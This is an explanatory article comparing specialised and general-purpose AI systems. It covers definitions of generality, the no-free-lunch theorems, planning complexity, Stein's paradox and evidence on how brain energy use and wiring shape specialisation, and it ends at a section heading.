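# Specialised machines versus general-purpose intelligence

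## What do "specialised" and "general" mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A chess engine only plays chess. A chat model such as ChatGPT can translate a letter, repair a spreadsheet formula and explain a court ruling in one conversation. Researchers disagree about whether the field should build many systems that each do one kind of work or one system that combines many functions.

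For decades the choice between specialised and general systems hardly arose in practice, because only specialised ones worked well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later programs overtook the best human players of Go and shogi, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino-acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts all of these as superhuman performance on single tasks, but describes a clear trend towards general-purpose systems. The end point of this trend is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Other writers define it differently, and much of the disagreement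 over specialisation comes from such loose use of terms.

### Training, service and integration

Arguments about specialisation often fail to distinguish three properties of a system: the breadth of its training, the range of tasks it offers users, and whether it is a single system or several working together. A system can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, so an argument about one property may not apply to the others.

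Breadth of training is the range of data and tasks a system learned from. AlphaFold learned from proteins. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Whether broad training helps depends on transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Practice in algebra might help a model with physics. When learning one task makes performance at another worse, researchers call this negative transfer.

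Breadth of service is the range of tasks users can ask a system to do. A specialised system offers a small, well-defined set of tasks, however complex it is inside. A general system accepts a wide range of requests that nobody has fully listed. Some of these will be open-ended, meaning that nobody can specify the steps, and often the measure of success, beforehand. Working out why customers are leaving is an open-ended task, unlike finding the best move in a given game position.

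Integration means putting several functions in one system, so that they share information and internal machinery. The alternative is to separate them into modules, which are parts of a brain or machine that each do one job and exchange limited information with the rest. Two common designs fall between these extremes. A mixture of experts is a neural network that sends each piece of input through only a few of its many sub-networks. An orchestrator is a program or model that splits a job into parts and passes them to other models or tools.

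| System | Training | Tasks offered to users | One system or several? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Narrow | One: sequence in, structure out | One |
| Chess engine | Narrow | One: choose a move | One |
| Chat model built as a mixture of experts | Broad | Wide, not fully listed | One, with many sub-networks |
| Orchestrator with specialised tools | Often broad for the orchestrator, narrow for each tool | Wide, as far as the tools reach | Several |

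The protein predictor and the chess engine are narrow in both training and service, which may be why people treat the two as one property. Machine translation is narrow only in service. To translate arbitrary text well, a system needs some grasp of sport, chemistry, law and human motives, so developers train it on very large and unrestricted collections of text, even though all it does is turn text in one language into text in another. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concludes from this case that a system with a bounded task need not have bounded knowledge of the world. He cites Google's translation software of the time, in which one network handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than a single-pair model used. Translation is now one of thousands of tasks that chat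 models can do, but a service that only translates would still be a specialised system, even with a chat model inside it.

The mixture-of-experts design causes a different confusion. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, treat the use of this design as an admission that breadth comes from many specialised parts. That is a fair description of the network's internal structure, but the service still covers as wide a range of tasks as before. The experts also need not correspond to tasks a user would recognise. In the 2017 Google network that Drexler describes, they tended to specialise by syntax and meaning, and none could have been used on its own for legal work or chemistry.

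The leading systems of late 2026 are broad models that call tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, for parts of their work. They are general because they handle many kinds of task, but partly specialised because they rely on tools built for particular jobs.

### Counting tasks from the outside

Deciding whether a service is broad requires a method of counting tasks, and the obvious methods have flaws. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) discusses several of these methods. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system is more general if its uses are more diverse. But when a language model translates messages on a social network, its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or merely "predicting the next token" (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the looser the description, the more general the same software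 appears. Financial measures work no better. According to a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft privately tied generality to revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. By a measure of that kind, Aladdin, the trading software of the investment firm BlackRock, would count as far more general than a language model.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. They count the tasks available through its application programming interface (API) and ignore what the system does internally. Most software has an API, which is a list of the commands that other programs may send it, and each command is roughly one task.

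An enormous system can therefore be specialised. A recommendation engine may have trillions of parameters and still do only one thing for its users, which is to suggest content. Similarly, a manufacturer with a single product has accounts, sales and personnel departments that its customers do not see. Internal parts do not distinguish general systems from specialised ones, because any program, however versatile, breaks down into simple fixed operations that logic circuits carry out.

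The outside view is also useful in practice, because engineers can examine a short, well-specified list of services far more thoroughly than a long or vague one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. Because it does only that, cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and virtually all complex modern software now uses it as a module.

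The definition is not fully rigorous, as its authors concede. For example, a language model may have a single command, "continue this text", through which a user can request almost anything. Counting commands would put the model in the same class as SHA-256. Counting the requests that users can sensibly make would classify it as general, as people ordinarily do, but nobody can state that number. It seems better to define a general system as one with no complete list of such requests than as one with a high count of them.

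Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 to grade how general a system is separately from how well it does its tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises their scheme. It grades AlphaGo, the company's Go program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. A "competent" general system would have to match the median skilled adult across most tasks, and the systems of 2024 fell short of that.

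### Able to do, able to learn

"General" can also describe either of two abilities that Drexler separates, learning and performing. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already performing well. An expert who lost the power to form long-term memories would still solve hard problems. The two abilities are hard to separate in humans, but developers routinely separate them in software. They train a model, then release a fixed version that performs without learning and can be copied to any number of machines. Drexler's wider proposal, which recasts general intelligence as an open-ended supply of AI services, builds on this separation. Language models have since made the distinction a little less clear, because a model whose parameters no longer change can pick up a new format or a simple game from a few examples in the user's message. This learning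 does not persist unless someone stores it.

A system might be general because it can already do many things, or because it could learn to do them. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the published definitions of AGI by this distinction and by scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

"Anything at all" corresponds to universal intelligence, which means competence over all computable environments, that is, every situation that a computer program could simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

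$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent being tested and $E$ is the set of all computable environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The score $\Upsilon$ is the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in $E$. Simpler environments get more weight, with each additional bit of $K(\mu)$ halving an environment's weight.

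No human comes near the maximum. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place it at the far end of a continuum, with human-level AGI much earlier on it. A theoretical agent called AIXI attains the maximum by construction, but no computer can run it, and real machines can only approximate it. General intelligence in the everyday sense requires far less, only reasonable competence across the range of things people do. People arguing about general intelligence easily confuse the two senses, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has accused the AI researcher Yann LeCun of doing so.

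### The two positions

Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues make the most ambitious case for specialisation in a 2026 paper. They argue that humans are not general. Evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people overlook the vast range of tasks at which they are hopeless. Humans are useful anyway, so in the paper's account usefulness cannot depend on generality. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that because energy and computing power are finite, a system that concentrates them on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads them over many. In support, they cite the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of all-purpose algorithms. They expect a machine built to fold both proteins and laundry to lose to a specialist at each. Where a job needs several skills, they recommend that engineers build the strongest specialists available and deliberately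 design how those specialists work together.

They propose replacing AGI with a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. SAI prescribes no particular architecture, but the paper names two promising routes: self-supervised learning, in which a system finds structure in unlabelled data, and world models, which are internal models that predict how the environment will respond to actions. In Drexler's terms, the goal is less narrow than the paper's title suggests. SAI may have only a few skills at a given moment, but its capacity to learn must be wider than any person's, and many readers would call that general. The paper rejects the word on the grounds that it misleads the field about what to build.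 It also criticises definitions based on performance because the list of tasks to test never ends, but measuring learning speed requires choosing tasks too, and the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

On the generalist side, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego claimed in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current large language models already constitute AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. It does not require perfection or mastery of every task, which no individual human has, nor does it require a human-like design or superhuman ability. They group the evidence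 into rising tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, of the kind that Alan Turing's imitation game tests; another group at the university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and his co-authors say frontier models meet both of these tiers. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans achieve either.

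Goldfeder and colleagues cite the *Nature* comment as a sign that the term is confused, and they deny that language alone is enough for intelligence. They prefer tests like the one suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Chen and his co-authors argue against requiring a body by citing Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost wholly through text and synthesised speech. Even if Chen and his co-authors are right about today's models, their claim establishes only that a broad system can exist. It leaves open whether such a system does any particular job better or more cheaply than a specialist would, which is the basis of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument.

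## Does mathematics rule out a system that is good at everything?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists partly on mathematical grounds, citing the no free lunch theorem, the finite-energy argument and how hard planning problems can be. These arguments are weaker than they would need to be to settle much of the dispute without experiments, and a theorem from statistics favours general systems.

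### The no free lunch theorems

Several theorems go by the name "no free lunch", and they concern algorithms that must go beyond the data they have. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered learning algorithms, which see some inputs with their correct labels and have to predict the labels of other inputs. He proved, loosely speaking, that for any two such algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on unseen inputs in equally many possible problems.

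In the smallest interesting case, each input is two bits, so there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. The learner has seen three of the four labels.

| Input | Label seen | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | not seen | 0 | 1 |

There are $2^4 = 16$ ways to label four inputs, and the three known labels eliminate fourteen of them. The two that remain, rules A and B, disagree on the input 11. A learner that guesses 0 there is right only under rule A, and one that guesses 1 is right only under rule B. If the two rules are equally likely, each learner has an expected accuracy of 50% on the fourth input, the same as a coin toss. This holds whichever three labels the learner saw, so the average over all sixteen labellings is also 50%.

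The result depends on treating the two rules as equally likely. Suppose the bits are the readings of two smoke detectors and the label records whether there is a fire. Anyone who knows this will guess 1 when both detectors go off. If the bits are instead the positions of two switches for a stairwell light, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up, the right guess is 0. The three observed labels are the same in both cases, so choosing between the rules requires knowledge from outside the data. Machine-learning researchers call a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others its inductive bias.

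Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search, where an algorithm tries one candidate after another in the hope of finding the best. For any two search algorithms $A$ and $B$,

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, A) = \sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, B)$$

Here $f$ runs over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, and $\Phi$ is any measure of the quality of the scores the algorithm has found after $m$ different tries. As a consequence, an algorithm looking for the lowest point in a landscape does just as well, on average, by always heading uphill as by always heading downhill. Nearly all of the landscapes in the sum are noise, in which the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next. The result sounds absurd because people picture real landscapes instead.

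### Which problems does the world contain?

Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to mean that no general-purpose algorithm works best on every problem. They conclude that nobody can build AGI if its definition covers everything computable. They add that, in practice, an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem.

Taken literally, the claim about "everything" is correct. No learner can get both the smoke detectors and the stairwell light right from the same three labels alone. But the theorem gives specialists no advantage. AlphaFold's learning method would also do no better than guessing if its results were averaged over every conceivable relation between amino-acid sequences and shapes. It works because real proteins have regularities that suit its design. Broad and narrow learners both need assumptions that fit the problems they will face. Specialisation helps here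 only if different tasks call for assumptions that one learner cannot combine.

Much therefore depends on which problems actually arise. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) discusses a 1995 objection by Rao and colleagues that weighting all possible problems equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. However many examples a learner has seen, the next label is still equally likely to be either of the two options, because for every rule that fits those examples, an equally weighted rule also fits them but gives the opposite label in the next case. Under that assumption, all learners perform equally well on average.

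The tie also holds only under a strict condition. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharpened version of the search theorem, in which all algorithms tie over a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the candidates of any problem always produces another problem in the set. Real landscapes fail this condition, because shuffling the heights in a mountain range produces a jumble of spikes unlike any real landscape. Igel and Toussaint report that the problem classes people meet in practice are also unlikely to satisfy it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for functions of real numbers, where no such theorems hold outside a few extreme cases. This result matters less for digital computers, which handle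 only finitely many values.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compared real data with the data the theorem assumes. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the $K$ of Legg and Hutter's formula, but applied it to data instead of environments. Almost all possible data are incompressible. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be produced by a program at least eleven bits shorter than the string. Goldblum and colleagues proved that if the labels in a large enough dataset are random, then very probably no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing. But using trained networks, they compressed the real labels of two standard image collections, and of most of the tables they tested, to well below the length that random labels would need.

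That shows only that each field has regularities. Each field might still have its own kind and so need its own learner. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues trained a convolutional network on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks are designed for pictures, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false of the columns in a table. The network still predicted well, and a general preference for simple rules could account for nearly all of its success.

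They found the same preference in language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random parameters, tended to produce simple sequences. One bias therefore seems able to serve many fields. This does not show that a general learner is best in each field, because a model that can learn from tables may still do worse than a method designed for them.

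Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues can support either side. A small image network did well with little training data, and a large one did well with plenty. To avoid having to choose between them by hand, the researchers combined the two, with a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well in both situations. An advocate of specialisation could fairly answer that the combined learner contains two specialists. Goldblum and colleagues also concede that transformers, the design behind current language models, have limits. A standard transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

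### Wolpert's defence

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes equal weighting of problems as a tool for proving results about other distributions, not as a claim that all problems are equally likely. Wolpert and Macready had already granted that no practitioner faces a uniform distribution. He argues that to choose an algorithm, someone has to know what structure the world has, not just that it has some. Averaged over all the ways in which problems could be distributed, algorithms again perform equally well. On this view, a preference for short programs is one more assumption about the world, and a proof that starts from it does not refute the theorem.

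Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging equally over distributions needs a justification just as much as averaging equally over problems did, and that Wolpert has not supplied one. They keep a weaker theorem that needs no equal weights: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so none of them is universal. Many standard methods, however, take not only data but also a set of candidate models selected by the user, so the same general procedure can run with different assumptions on different tasks.

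Wolpert seems right that no theorem guarantees that the world is simple. This is only weak support for specialisation, because no theorem guarantees a specialised system's assumptions either. A protein predictor and a chat model both rely on regularities that people found by experience. The remaining disagreement is about how wide a range of problems a single set of assumptions works for, and the evidence on that comes from experiments.

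### Finite energy and endless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues present their finite-energy argument as another way to frame the theorem. With finite energy, the amount available for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit.

The energy argument is separate from the no free lunch theorems and needs its own support. The theorems would hold for a machine with unlimited energy, and Wolpert and Macready explicitly leave running time out of their measure of performance.

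Mathematics partly rules out a system that is good at everything. If a system has finite resources $E$ and each task requires at least an amount $c$ that no other task can use, the system can master at most $E/c$ tasks, so it cannot master an infinite list of them. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines does not avoid this limit, because it assumes enough time and memory.

The division does not have to be equal, though. Legg and Hutter's formula favours simple environments so strongly that a finite number of them carry nearly all of the total weight. A finite machine could therefore in principle score close to the maximum while neglecting almost all environments, although this does not show how to find such a machine. Goldfeder and colleagues classify Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because strong ability across every computable environment would exceed any finite resources, but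 a high score does not require such broad ability.

The argument is weakest in its most important case, the comparison between a specialist and a system with a long but finite list of tasks. There it works only if the tasks share nothing, so that energy used on one does not help with the others. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten tasks each require 90 units of training on common skills, such as reading and arithmetic, and 10 units on material specific to that task. Ten separate specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one system that learns the common skills once would need 190. Given the full 1,000 units, that system could use 91 on the specific part of each task, where each specialist uses 10. If the tasks had no skills in common, the two approaches would need the same amount of training, and if the tasks interfered with each other, the joint system could need more.

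Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Their own proposal depends on this, since it uses self-supervised learning to supply generic knowledge that a system can then apply to particular tasks. They worry about negative transfer, which occurs when tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions, but how often that happens is an empirical question.

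They also accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They write that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins. The no free lunch theorems are about having the right assumptions. If hand-built assumptions matter less each year, the specialist's remaining advantage is that it concentrates data and computation on one task. Their case then has to rest on the resource argument, which fails to the extent that tasks overlap.

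### How hard is planning?

Much of what people mean by a machine that can "do anything" is planning, or choosing a series of actions that leads to a goal. Goldfeder and colleagues cite results by Bylander (1994) and by Littman and colleagues (1998) to show that planning is intractable in the worst case. Bylander studied STRIPS, a classic format for planning problems that describes a situation as a list of true-or-false facts. Each action requires certain facts to hold beforehand and changes certain facts. A problem with 100 facts has $2^{100}$ possible situations, or about $10^{30}$. For the hardest problems, the time that every known method takes grows exponentially with the number of facts. Littman and colleagues found similar worst-case difficulty when the outcomes of actions are uncertain.

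A worst-case result concerns the hardest problems of each size. To prove one, a mathematician only has to show that such problems exist, even if they are rare or contrived, so the proof does not establish how long a typical problem takes. The result also applies to a specific requirement, often that a method be guaranteed to solve every problem in the class, and people usually accept a weaker one.

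Toy blocks show how large the gap can be between the number of possible arrangements and the work needed to reach a chosen one. Suppose twenty numbered blocks stand in several stacks and someone wants them stacked differently. The blocks can form more than $2 \times 10^{18}$ different single towers, and arrangements with several stacks add to that number. But a planner can put every block on the table and build the new stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, takes at most forty moves and needs almost no computation, though a shorter plan may exist.

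The blocks also illustrate Goldfeder and colleagues' point that an agent which restricts its problems can exploit their structure and avoid the worst case. They acknowledge that planning can succeed in practice, but argue, reasonably, that there is no reason to expect breadth across arbitrary environments to take little computation. Specialists do not necessarily have an easier time, however, because the difficulty belongs to the class of problems. A specialist in a hard class faces it too, while a general system can use the block method whenever it recognises a block problem. Recognising the problem takes some computation, but probably far less than an unrestricted search. The worst-case results would be strong evidence against general systems only if such systems had to solve every problem by the same exhaustive method.

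### Stein's paradox

A result from statistics gives a reason to handle separate tasks together. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of several quantities and uses each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that with three or more quantities, a method that combines the measurements has a lower total expected squared error, whatever the true values are. The quantities can be unrelated. It is enough that the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

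Stein and Willard James published an explicit formula in 1961. For $p$ measurements $X_1, \dots, X_p$, each with noise of variance 1, the James–Stein estimate of the $i$-th quantity is

$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{p-2}{X_1^2 + \dots + X_p^2}\right) X_i$$

The formula multiplies every measurement by the same factor, which depends on all of them. If ten measurements have squares that add up to 16, the factor is $1 - 8/16$, and each estimate is half of its measurement. Shrinking helps because noise makes the squares of the measurements add up, on average, to $p$ more than the squares of the true values. Together, the measurements indicate how strong the correction should be.

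Take ten quantities whose true means are all zero. Separate estimates have an expected squared error of 1 each, so the total is 10. The total for the James–Stein estimates is

$$p - (p-2)^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{X_1^2 + \dots + X_p^2}\right]$$

When all the means are zero, the expectation equals $1/(p-2)$, so the total is $10 - 8 = 2$. This is the most favourable case, because the formula shrinks every estimate towards zero, which is the true value. If all ten means were 3, the total would be about 9.3. The gain gets smaller as the true means move away from zero, but it is always positive.

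Pooling is guaranteed to reduce only the total expected error. Suppose nine of the means are zero and the tenth is 3. The total expected error falls from 10 to about 6, and for each of the nine it falls from 1 to about 0.35. For the tenth it rises from 1 to about 2.8, because the other nine pull its estimate towards zero. Pooling is therefore better for someone who needs all ten numbers, but a separate estimate is better for someone who cares only about the tenth. The paradox does not refute the protein-folding claim of Goldfeder and colleagues, because that claim is about performance on one task and Stein's guarantee covers only the sum.

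Stein's paradox does not contradict the no free lunch theorems. Wolpert's learning theorem applies when predictions are scored only as right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that with squared error, the measure used in Stein's result, some algorithms have an advantage over others even without assumptions about the problem.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation but count the paradox among the best arguments against their position. They see it as possible theoretical support for scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve as developers add data and computing power. Their example is a recommendation system, which predicts a user's taste much better if it also learns from similar users. They overstate the theorem when they write that pooling beats any separate estimators. Pooling beats the usual ones, which take each measurement at face value, but it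 cannot beat a separate estimator that always gives zero when the true values are zero.

They object that the paradox is about information and ignores computation. A learner that uses all the data may need far more resources than one that uses a small part. They note that scientists, who could in principle all study everything, have formed specialised communities. The James–Stein formula needs little more than a sum of squares, so the objection applies to large models trained on everything, where pooling data takes substantial computation.

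Their more serious objection is that Stein's setting assumes no one has falsified the data. If a malicious user can add false records to a shared pool, this may harm every task that draws on it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of fake accounts on social networks, which gained enormous influence over what billions of people see once platforms began to base each user's recommendations on the behaviour of others. The harm done by a false record depends on the method. In the James–Stein formula, a single extremely large value pushes the shrinking factor close to 1, so the other estimates only lose the benefit of pooling. Many false values near zero are worse, because they pull the genuine estimates toward zero.

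## Why did evolution put many functions in one brain, and do its reasons hold for machines?

Both sides can cite biology. Supporters of general systems can point out that evolution put finding food, recognising companions and remembering routes in one organ. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that limited resources and competing objectives predictably lead to specialisation in biology, and that AI systems face the same pressure. Both arguments depend on the constraints that shaped brains also applying to machines, and some apply much more than others.

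### Energy

The human brain uses a lot of energy for its size. According to Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution*, the brain of a 65 kg man makes up 2% of his weight but uses 14.6 of the 90.6 watts that his body consumes at rest, or 16%. Other estimates put the share nearer 20%. The brain of an average mammal of the same weight uses about 3 watts, yet by Aiello's figures the man's whole body uses no more energy at rest than the mammal's. Some other part of his body must therefore use less than it does in the mammal.

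Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, proposed that the energy saving came from the gut. They compared human organs with those expected in a primate of human size. The brain was 850 g heavier than expected and the gut 781 g lighter, about 60% of its expected weight. A kilogram of either tissue uses roughly the same power, so the smaller gut would offset most of the larger brain's extra energy use. Other organs offered less scope for saving energy. The heart and kidneys have to match the size of the body, and the liver supplies the brain with glucose. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that offsetting the brain's extra use would mean replacing 19 kg of it, 70% of the body's total, with tissue that uses none. A small gut needs food that is easy to digest, such as meat, ripe fruit and oily seeds. Aiello therefore thinks that a better diet allowed the brain to grow,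 but did not necessarily cause the growth.

Across 18 primate species, those with relatively large guts tended to have relatively small brains, but the pattern did not hold in a wider sample. In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) examined 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found that species with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts or less of any other energy-intensive organ, and they concluded that this refuted the hypothesis. Species with larger brains did have less body fat. Navarrete and colleagues interpret brains and fat as alternative protections against starvation, since an animal can either live off its reserves or use its intelligence to find food. They suggest that humans could sustain large brains because their food supply became steadier and they used less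 energy for movement, growth and reproduction.

Humans also seem to use more energy in total. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) reports that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, after adjusting for body size and activity. That is more than the entire human brain needs, which is about 300 by Aiello's figures. Much of the difference came from a higher metabolic rate at rest, which casts doubt on the puzzle that the expensive-tissue hypothesis was meant to solve.

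Comparisons between species can't establish what causes what, because species differ in many ways at once. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues therefore bred guppies for brain size relative to body length (*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, 2013). They split each of three separate populations into a large-brained line and a small-brained line. A guppy's brain can be weighed only after dissection, so they let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains. They kept the offspring of the pairs with the largest relative brain size for the large-brained lines and those of the pairs with the smallest for the small-brained lines. After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9% between the two groups.

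The one measurable gain from larger brains was that females from the large-brained lines did better at learning whether two symbols or four signalled food. Males showed no such difference. The drawbacks were clearer. Large-brained males had guts about 20% smaller, large-brained females had guts about 8% smaller, and large-brained pairs produced about 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

Later experiments complicated the result for learning. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that the test had shown better learning, and Kotrschal and colleagues defended their reading in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, then found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster, so the earlier test may have given males too little reason to try. But *Brain size does not predict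 learning strategies* reached the conclusion in its title after a later experiment in which 96 females of the seventh generation learned a rule that kept reversing. The lines had already differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons by the fifth generation.

The claim that large brains have drawbacks is better supported. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, large-brained guppies neither ate more eagerly nor digested food more efficiently, and the females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks. Mice of the genus *Peromyscus* and African vlei rats have smaller brains high in the mountains than lower down, which is consistent with a limit on energy or oxygen, according to *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*. Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy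 result to other species, since different animals may make different trade-offs. It seems safe to conclude that a large brain has some drawback for an animal, though the drawback may vary.

A machine doesn't face this limit in the same form. An animal can use only the energy it gets from food, while a computer can take power from a grid. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can draw 700 watts, nearly fifty times as much as a human brain, and developers run thousands of them together. They pay for the electricity but don't have to remove another function to get it. Phones and drones are closer to the animal's situation because their batteries limit how much energy they can use.

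The biological evidence also concerns brain size, so it is little help in deciding how many functions a brain should have. The guppies with larger brains did not take on more kinds of task. Scarce energy could even favour combining functions, because an animal that uses the same eyes and the same memory of places for feeding and fleeing need not maintain two sets. This is the same saving as in the invented example of ten tasks with common skills.

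### Wiring

Suppose that every unit in a network has a direct link to every other. Each of $N$ units has $N-1$ links, and counting them this way includes each link twice, so the total is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

Linking every unit in a network directly to every other takes 499,500 links for 1,000 units and about 50 million for 10,000 units, which is about a hundred times as many links for ten times as many units.

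The fibres that connect neurons in a brain take up room. Suppose that each neuron connects to a fixed share of all the others, and that fibres of constant thickness fill most of the brain. The number of fibres then grows as $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. Their average length grows with the brain's width, which is proportional to $V^{1/3}$, where $V$ is the brain's volume. Hence $V \propto N^2 V^{1/3}$, which gives $V \propto N^3$. A brain with ten times as many neurons would have a thousand times the volume.

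Ringo (1991) argued from this kind of scaling in *Neuronal Interconnection as a Function of Brain Size* that larger brains have to connect each neuron to a smaller share of the others. With direct connections to only a small part of the brain, neurons must do much of their processing with their neighbours, and regions come to do different jobs. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and one with 7,000 connections, a typical figure for the cortex, can reach at most one in ten million of the others directly.

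Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain unless the fibres get thicker, and thicker fibres take up more room. In *Time Is of the Essence* (1994), Ringo and three colleagues suggested that slow communication between the two halves of a large brain encourages each half to specialise, because some calculations have to finish before an answer could arrive from the other half.

Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A Universal Scaling Law Between Gray Matter and White Matter of Cerebral Cortex*, studied how much room long connections take up in real brains. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and local connections, and white matter contains the long fibres. Using published measurements of 59 mammal species, from pygmy shrews to elephants, they found that the volume of white matter $W$ grows with the volume of grey matter $G$ as

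$$W \propto G^{1.23}$$

A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about seventeen times as much white matter.

They derived nearly the same exponent from geometry. If each square millimetre of cortex sends out the same bundle of long fibres, the total cross-section of the fibres grows with the area of the cortex, which is $G$ divided by its thickness. In a compact brain, the average fibre length grows as $G^{1/3}$. Multiplying cross-section by length gives the volume of the fibres, which would grow as $G^{4/3}$ if the thickness were constant. Because the cortex thickens roughly as $G^{0.1}$, the exponent falls to about 1.23. Long-distance wiring therefore takes up a larger share of larger brains, even though each neuron connects to very few others.

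These results explain why a large brain has specialised regions, but they don't show that the animal should do fewer kinds of task. An elephant's cortex can divide its work among many areas while the elephant still does everything it needs to do. Ringo's argument is therefore about integration, and an engineer could accept all of it and still build a system that offers a wide range of services.

Wiring constrains machines less than brains, and in a different way. A connection in an artificial network is a number in memory, so two units can be linked however far apart they appear on a diagram. Networks routinely connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. But the quadratic growth still adds computation. A standard transformer compares each token in a text with all the tokens before it, so a text of 10,000 tokens requires roughly 50 million comparisons each time a part of the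 network performs this step.

Distance also matters in computer hardware. Horowitz (2014) estimated in *Computing's Energy Problem* that fetching a number from memory outside a processor takes hundreds of times as much energy as a simple calculation with it. The largest models also run across many chips, and links between chips are much slower than links within one. Engineers so try to keep related calculations close together, and some use a mixture of experts to save computation. Some of the pressure towards local processing in brains applies to machines too, but engineers have far more freedom in how they respond to it.

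### When simulated networks become modular

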